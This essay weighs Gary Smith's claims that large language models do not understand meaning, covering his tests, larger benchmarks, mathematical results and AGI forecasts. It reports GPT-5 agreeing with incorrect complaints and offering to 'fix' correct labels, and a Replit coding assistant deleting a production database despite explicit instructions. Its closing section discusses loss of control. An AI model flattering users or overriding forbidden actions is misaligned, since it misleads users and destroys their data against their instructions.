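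The other prompt asked for a picture of a possum with five labelled body parts. The possum looked reasonable, but four of the five labels were wrong. The nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot. In a follow-up, Mind Matters' *GPT 5.0 Doesn’t Understand But Is Eager to Please*, a typing error turned "possum" into "posse", and GPT-5 drew a group of cowboys with similar mistakes. Smith then complained about labels that were correct. GPT-5 agreed with him each time and offered to fix them.

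Later in the year he asked GPT-5 to explain the comedian Will Rogers's joke that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. The joke depends on a real statistical effect. If one group has scores of 4, 6 and 8 (average 6) and another has scores of 1 and 3 (average 2), moving the person with 4 to the second group raises the first average to 7 and the second to about 2.7. Both averages rise because 4 is below the first group's original average and above the second's. The joke mocks California by implying that people of below-average intelligence in Oklahoma were above average there.

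Smith asked the question six times, each time in a new chat. According to Mind Matters' *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent*, GPT-5 recognised the effect but explained it wrongly five times, by assuming that Californians were the more intelligent group. In one answer, Oklahoma averaged 95, California 105 and the migrants 100, but with those numbers both states' averages would fall. Explanations of the effect are common online, so Smith has a good argument that a lack of data was not the problem.

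### Five models and two exam questions

Smith's most systematic test used the first question from each of two books of exercises he had written for students. One question illustrates the Will Rogers effect in reverse. A children's baseball league changes from six teams in each of its two divisions to seven in the upper and five in the lower. The players who move up are probably better than the lower division's average and worse than the upper's, so both averages fall.

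The other is about a machine that pays out a dollar a year for ten years. An investment website had valued it at $3.52, the sum that grows to $10 in ten years at 11%. The student has to say whether the machine is worth more than $3.52, less, or exactly that amount. It is worth more, because nine of the ten dollars arrive before the final year.

He put both questions to five models twice, in new chats, and published the results in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models*.

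| Model | Baseball question | Dollar machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 2 correct | 0 of 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Copilot | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Half of the 20 answers were right. On the dollar machine, the models got four out of ten right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing among three options. Smith was more struck by the four cases in which a model contradicted itself. He argued that a model that really understood a question would give essentially the same answer both times.

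It is reasonable to expect consistent answers from someone who fully understands the material. The models' contradictory answers show that they did not have a firm grasp of the two problems, but they may have had a partial grasp rather than none. A student who half understands present values might also get the question right one day and wrong the next, and a model in a new chat usually has no record of its earlier answer to stay consistent with.

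### Gemini 3 and the possum, 2026

In January 2026 Smith gave the possum prompt to Google's Gemini 3, and all five labels were correct. A day later he tried again and got a more realistic drawing with six labels instead of five, all correct. He suspected that Google's trainers had seen his article and taught the model this particular answer.

So Smith changed the prompt. When he asked for a possum with six labelled parts, Gemini used nonsense words such as "fileiinspie". It also did badly with a kangaroo and a rabbit, and its second attempt at the six-part possum had seven wrong labels. By then he was convinced, but he ran the original prompt once more before writing up the results, and Gemini got it wrong.

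Smith changed his mind, as he explained in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable*. He still thought the model did not know what the labels meant and that post-training could be fragile, but he now put more weight on the randomness of the answers, which he said causes problems in testing and using LLMs. This was the second time he had suspected human patching and then withdrawn the idea, and he deserves some credit for running the check that led him to do so.

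*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how far test results predict what models do, distinguishes sampling stability, which is how much answers vary when the same prompt runs again, from perturbation stability, which is how much they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Smith wanted to measure perturbation stability, but he needed to measure sampling stability first. At that point he had three drawings from the original prompt and four from variants, and the only two correct ones came from the original prompt. If the two correct drawings had fallen at random among the seven, both would have come from the original prompt one time in seven. The drawings are therefore weak evidence that the variants were harder for Gemini than the original.

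### How much a few chosen questions can prove

The Will Rogers test has a similar problem. GPT-5 failed in five of six tries, an observed failure rate of 83%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to over 99%. Six tries are enough to conclude that GPT-5 often got the joke wrong, but too few to tell whether it did so nearly always or less than half the time, or whether the next model was slightly or much better.

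It is also uncertain which model Smith tested. "GPT-5" was a family of models, and ChatGPT chose between them automatically. On 9 August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick's warning that people who ask GPT-5 a question "sometimes get the best available AI & sometimes get one of the worst". Six new chats might have gone to more than one of these models.

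Smith says he does not cherry-pick. He gave GPT-5 three prompts in August 2025 and reported all three. This rules out the worst kind of selection, in which a tester tries dozens of prompts and publishes only the funniest failures. But he had already seen other models have trouble with the rotated board, and he wrote that he was not at all surprised when GPT-5 did too. Questions that a tester expects a model to fail cannot show how often it fails on the questions people normally ask.

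The possum test has a separate problem, because drawing a labelled picture requires more than knowing what a nose is. The linguist Mark Liberman got equally absurd labels when he asked GPT-5 to draw a cat and a human hand. When he uploaded an existing picture and asked GPT-5 to label it, it "did OK", he reports in Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025). This was a single example, however, and one reader noticed that a label for a hand pointed at empty space. If a model can label someone else's picture but not its own, the fault probably lies in how it generates images and places text on them. Smith's text questions are better evidence about whether models understand meaning.

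None of Smith's tests has a human comparison group. He assumes that people would do well, and he is surely right about the questions on the stairs and the possum's tail. His assumption is less certain for the card puzzle and the car loan, and he concedes that some people would make GPT-5's mistake about the loan.

Some of Smith's readers objected that nobody would ask a chatbot to evaluate a pointless rotation of a tic-tac-toe board. He replied in Mind Matters that his examples "are not just 'gotchas'" but are meant to show clearly that LLMs are inherently unreliable. Odd questions can reveal unreliability, because a model that ranks three identical boards by difficulty might make a similar error where it matters. But the claim that LLMs are inherently unreliable also covers future models, so examples from one year's models cannot establish it.

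### Retests and larger tests

Gelman doubts that it does. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) he describes a cycle in which a company claims that its AI can do something, Smith shows that it cannot, and a year later it can, "or something like it". His example of a failure is o1's response to a chess variant described to it by Abhijit Mahabal, a correspondent of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The bishops and knights swap both starting squares and moves, so the game plays exactly as before, but o1's reply praised the variant's "fresh layer of complexity". Gelman remarks that he might say something similar about a game he knew less well if he was not fully paying attention.

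Readers of that post tried the questions on newer models in January 2026. One reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking saw through the chess variant immediately. Another found that Gemini 3's fast mode "failed miserably" while its slower thinking mode recognised the mistake. A third gave Gemini 3 Pro the rotated tic-tac-toe board. The model first raised the possibility of a rotation after every move, then correctly explained that a single turn at the start changes nothing. These are single runs, and the models may have seen the puzzles and their answers, which were already online. Still, the difference between Gemini's two modes suggests that some of these failures come from answering too quickly.

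Larger tests can address several of these weaknesses. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in fours, with one original question and three close variants. Like Smith, they looked for questions that a model would get wrong, and kept an original only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. But they then ran 18 models repeatedly, and left out image generation because it is hard to mark objectively.

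The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to succeed all four times within a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, while one of the weaker models in the study scored only 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Randomly scattered errors would explain most of the drop among the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time would be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. The top five models also answered at least one question correctly in every family. These results look more like occasional slips than ignorance of what the words mean. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the study. Extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

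Smith can fairly say that a system which fails one easy family of questions in thirteen is unreliable. But this is a much lower failure rate than five in six, on questions that the researchers had chosen because models got them wrong.

Where researchers have included people, the gap between people and models has mostly closed. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems on which nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers wrote that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that sentence out. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about the positions of objects, sometimes after one has moved. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real scenes, but people did better than all the untuned models on simulated ones. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison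 is rough.

Smith complains that LLMs, when given an altered puzzle, answer the original one. People made the same kind of mistake in *FlowBench*. On questions about which object was nearer, where the movement had changed the answer, they got only 54% right, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement. Nobody would conclude from this that they did not know what "nearer" means.

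The systematic study that best supports Smith's argument is by Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues, who tested how well models could find the rule behind a sequence and predict what came next. Performance fell as the problems became more complex, even when they were of the same type, and some newer models did worse than older ones. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil concludes that the models are "patching together things that they've seen before", which is close to Smith's view. But Zenil designed the test to measure superintelligence, which he defines as flawless abstraction and prediction, and he says humans do not meet that standard either.

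## Smith's doubts about artificial general intelligence and the record since

Smith has argued since 2022 that LLMs will not lead to AGI. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release that November, he wrote in Mind Matters that building ever larger models was "not a road to AGI" but "a very expensive detour". The expense he had in mind was electricity and, even more, the time of talented people who could have been working on something else.

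In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth called in the *Financial Times* for a slower race to "God-like AI". Smith answered in Salon that such concerns were "almost certainly premature", because LLMs "do not even attempt to understand" what words mean. Two years later he quoted an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in developing LLMs and a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He concluded in Mind Matters that LLMs would not be "as powerful as was hoped, or feared".

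In late 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted AGI for 2025, and Elon Musk said that AI might do anything a human can within a year or two. Smith and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk replied in *The Promise of Artificial General Intelligence is Evaporating* (Mind Matters, 2024) that scaling would not produce AGI, "not now, not in 2 to 3 years, maybe never". Both deadlines have passed, and Smith and Funk were right. In February 2026 Smith challenged a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI that AI would fully automate most of the work of lawyers, accountants and other professionals within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. In *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients* (Mind Matters, 2026), he invited readers to bet on it.

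By January 2026 Smith was arguing in Mind Matters that AGI "is not imminent" and that scaling will not achieve it. In June he wrote in *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?* (2026), also in Mind Matters, that LLMs had so far "chalked up few successes and lots of collateral damage". The article does not mention mathematics, although an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry the month before. In early June Smith's author page listed nothing on AI and mathematics, and the best-known results in that area came later.

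Smith also complained on a Pomona College podcast that AGI is "definitely a moving goalpost". In Mind Matters' *A Realistic Direction for Artificial General Intelligence Today*, he asks whether a computer would have to match an average human, a Nobel laureate, or all the laureates put together. Without a fixed standard, his own forecast is hard to check too. His three reasons for thinking that expert post-training cannot fix LLMs are easier to test, because they concern what the models can do now.

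### Prompts that nobody anticipated

His first reason is that trainers can "patch billions of blunders" but cannot foresee every new one. If training on one problem helped only with that problem, an LLM would have been useless on the Jacobian conjecture, a question that no trainer could answer.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always land in different places, so the map is locally reversible. According to the conjecture, the whole map must then be reversible.

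On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output alone which point it came from. Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

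The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a blind search would probably have failed. For a general map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would all have to be zero, and each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The model also could not have copied the answer, since nobody had written it down.

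People still did part of the work. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and Alpöge knew what to do with the result. But Smith's first reason depends on training not carrying over to problems the trainers never foresaw, and here it did. This success is hand-picked, as are the failures Smith cites. One success is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, but it is little evidence of how often it happens.

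*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It also described some of the models' mathematical results as stunning and "at the level of PhD researchers", which is hard to reconcile with Smith's first reason.

A smaller incident from the same week in July supports Smith. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, probably because the news was too recent to be in its training text. A person can be out of date too, and Claude did ask whether the questioner had a source, but only after rejecting a true premise. An airline's chatbot could make the same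 mistake about a fare policy that changed last week.

### Subjective probabilities

Smith's second reason concerns subjective probabilities, meaning a person's degree of belief in an event that has no long record of similar cases. His example is a lawyer whose client has received a plea offer. Suppose the offer is two years in prison and a conviction at trial would bring ten. A client who cares only about expected prison time should accept if the chance of conviction is above 20%. The lawyer estimates that chance from the evidence, the jury and the prosecutor's competence. Smith writes that an LLM has "no means of coming up with subjective probabilities".

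An LLM will give a probability when asked, so it should be judged on whether its probabilities are reliable. A tester can check this by comparing many predictions with what happened. About one in five of the events given a probability of 20% should occur. Smith doesn't support his example with such a test of either LLMs or lawyers, so the example sets no standard for an LLM to meet.

Smith could still be right about plea bargains. The outcome of a trial may depend on how nervous a witness looks, which a lawyer can see but an LLM learns only if someone describes it. But the LLM lacks information here more than understanding, and a human lawyer who had never met the witness would have the same problem.

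Economic advice requires similar judgment. The economist Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did, though he would still keep those ten. He bases this claim on his own experience and gives almost no data, and many of his former colleagues objected to an earlier version of it.

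### Following instructions

The third reason is that an LLM following instructions it does not understand is not intelligent. Smith's example of a sensible product is TurboTax, American tax software in which an LLM writes the text users see, while experts supply the calculations and decide what to ask. He calls it useful, but no more intelligent than a pocket calculator.

That comparison works when the instructions spell out every step. But a person can also give only a goal, such as finding a counterexample that no one knows how to build. A system that could work out the steps itself for a wide enough range of goals would have general intelligence by Smith's own definition. Current systems still do this better for some goals than for others.

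METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results contrast with the Jacobian result, probably because a short calculation shows whether a counterexample works, while no quick check shows whether a new test is worth running. The tasks are close to what Smith means by critical thinking, and the models' results on them are better evidence for his argument than the possum example.

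### Programming

In August 2025, Smith and Funk wrote in *AI Is a Long Way From Replacing Software Coders*, published by Mind Matters, that LLMs "aren't nearly ready to take over programming from humans". They argued that a model that does not know what a piece of code is for cannot find logic errors in it, so people might lose more time debugging than they saved. They cited a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time.

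Those tools ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and models have improved a great deal since. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the time of AXRP's podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), from the month when Smith was testing Gemini 3. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America says the horizon was doubling every four months before that update, compared with the seven months that Smith and Funk quoted.

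Smith and Funk objected that a 50% success rate is far too low for real work. The complaint is still fair, since nobody should accept a day's worth of code unchecked if it fails half the time. But they also inferred that a stricter standard would reveal diminishing returns, which does not follow. Suppose a model completes half of all ten-hour tasks and 90% of one-hour tasks. Its time horizon is ten hours at the 50% standard and only one hour at the 90% standard, but both horizons can double at the same rate.

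They also pointed out that METR's tasks were tidier than real ones, with an average "messiness" score of 3.2 out of 16. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They remain weaker on work that is hard to score, but are improving.

An AI that can do a programmer's coding tasks can't necessarily replace the programmer, who also talks to clients and decides what to build. Smith often recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. Ten years later, Smith notes, demand for radiologists is stronger than ever. Programmers may keep their jobs too, but Smith and Funk expect this because they say LLMs cannot handle complex code, and that is largely no longer true.

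### Scaling or post-training

Smith argues that scaling has diminishing returns, just as a second chemistry textbook teaches a student less than the first, and a tenth teaches very little. He also criticised a 2022 paper whose graphs seemed to show models' abilities rising sharply beyond a certain size. The graphs had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the number of parameters by the same factor.

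Suppose that a model's score is the square root of its size. As the size goes from 1 to 100 to 10,000, the score goes from 1 to 10 to 100. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for size, these three points are evenly spaced horizontally, so the curve appears to rise steeply even though each added parameter contributes less than the one before. Smith is right that such a graph is consistent with diminishing returns. But diminishing returns make progress more expensive without setting a limit on it. The score in this example keeps rising as the size increases, and multiplying the size by 100 again would raise the score to 1,000.

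In late 2024 Smith and Funk took press reports of disappointing new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as signs of a plateau. METR's figures show no plateau since then, but developers also changed their methods. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

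Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training, which Smith had called "more promising" than scaling. But he was thinking of training by human experts. In Mind Matters, he cited the 100 or more investment bankers whom OpenAI reportedly hired to teach its models financial analysis. A checking program can mark far more attempts than bankers can, including solutions no expert thought of. So Smith was right to expect more from post-training than from bigger networks alone, but he underestimated how far post-training would generalise.

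Reinforcement learning and scaling are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power and Smith counts added computing power as scaling. Models now also use tools, for instance to run and test their own code. Public evidence does not show how much each of the three contributed. If reinforcement learning matters most, progress should be slowest where success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR found that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

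### How far off general intelligence may be

Some observers expect AI to advance much faster than Smith does. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

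Much of the disagreement is about whether gains on checkable tasks will spread to the rest of intellectual work. Smith expects that they won't, and the failed test designs are a reason to take his view seriously. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Furman's view of economic advice supports the opposite position, but it is one person's opinion.

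### Misplaced trust and loss of control

Smith thinks AI is dumb, and he fears that people who overrate computers will let them decide on loans, prison sentences and military strategy. In the Mind Matters article *Large Language Models are Still Smoke and Mirrors*, he writes that people should use LLMs only where mistakes do little harm, as in recommending films. He compares chatbots with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Users confided in it even though they knew it was a program.

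Court filings are Smith's best evidence of misplaced trust in AI. By February 2026, a website that tracks such cases listed nearly 1,000 in which a court had found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and that counts only the cases courts caught. These are clear examples because lawyers know how to look up a citation. Air Canada's chatbot is a less clear example. The airline misplaced its trust in the software, but a customer can reasonably believe what an airline's own service tells them about its fares without thinking that the software is clever.

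Another of his cases depends even less on people's opinion of AI. In the summer of 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change any code. Its users might have given it less access if they had thought less of it, but the damage happened because the assistant could delete the database and did something they had forbidden.

Serious harm depends on what a system can do, whether or not it understands what it is doing. Anthropic published two AI-derived results in code-breaking in July 2026, and a code-breaking method works equally well whether or not its inventor understood it. The economist Daron Acemoglu also sees a danger that does not require AGI. He suggests in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, that developers may be creating "distorted intelligence", meaning models with impressive capabilities that act against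 human objectives.

In Mind Matters' *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI*, Smith calls the debate over defining intelligence a distraction and says the relevant question is whether computers are competent to perform specific tasks. That question applies equally to harmful tasks.

People who worry about losing control of AI imagine a system that its operators cannot stop from pursuing an aim they did not intend. Unreliability offers some protection. If a plan has 50 steps, each step works 95% of the time and any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 78% of the time. These figures do not depend on whether the system understands what it is doing, and a system that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better. The protection therefore shrinks as models learn to complete longer tasks, so Smith's 2023 reassurance is weaker now than when he gave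 it.

Misplaced trust can lead to loss of control, because people who overrate a system give it more access and check it less. Smith and the people whose fears he called premature could therefore agree on many precautions. They would disagree about a system that proved competent. By Smith's standard, people could trust it with the task, but someone worried about control would want to know what else it might do with the same abilities.
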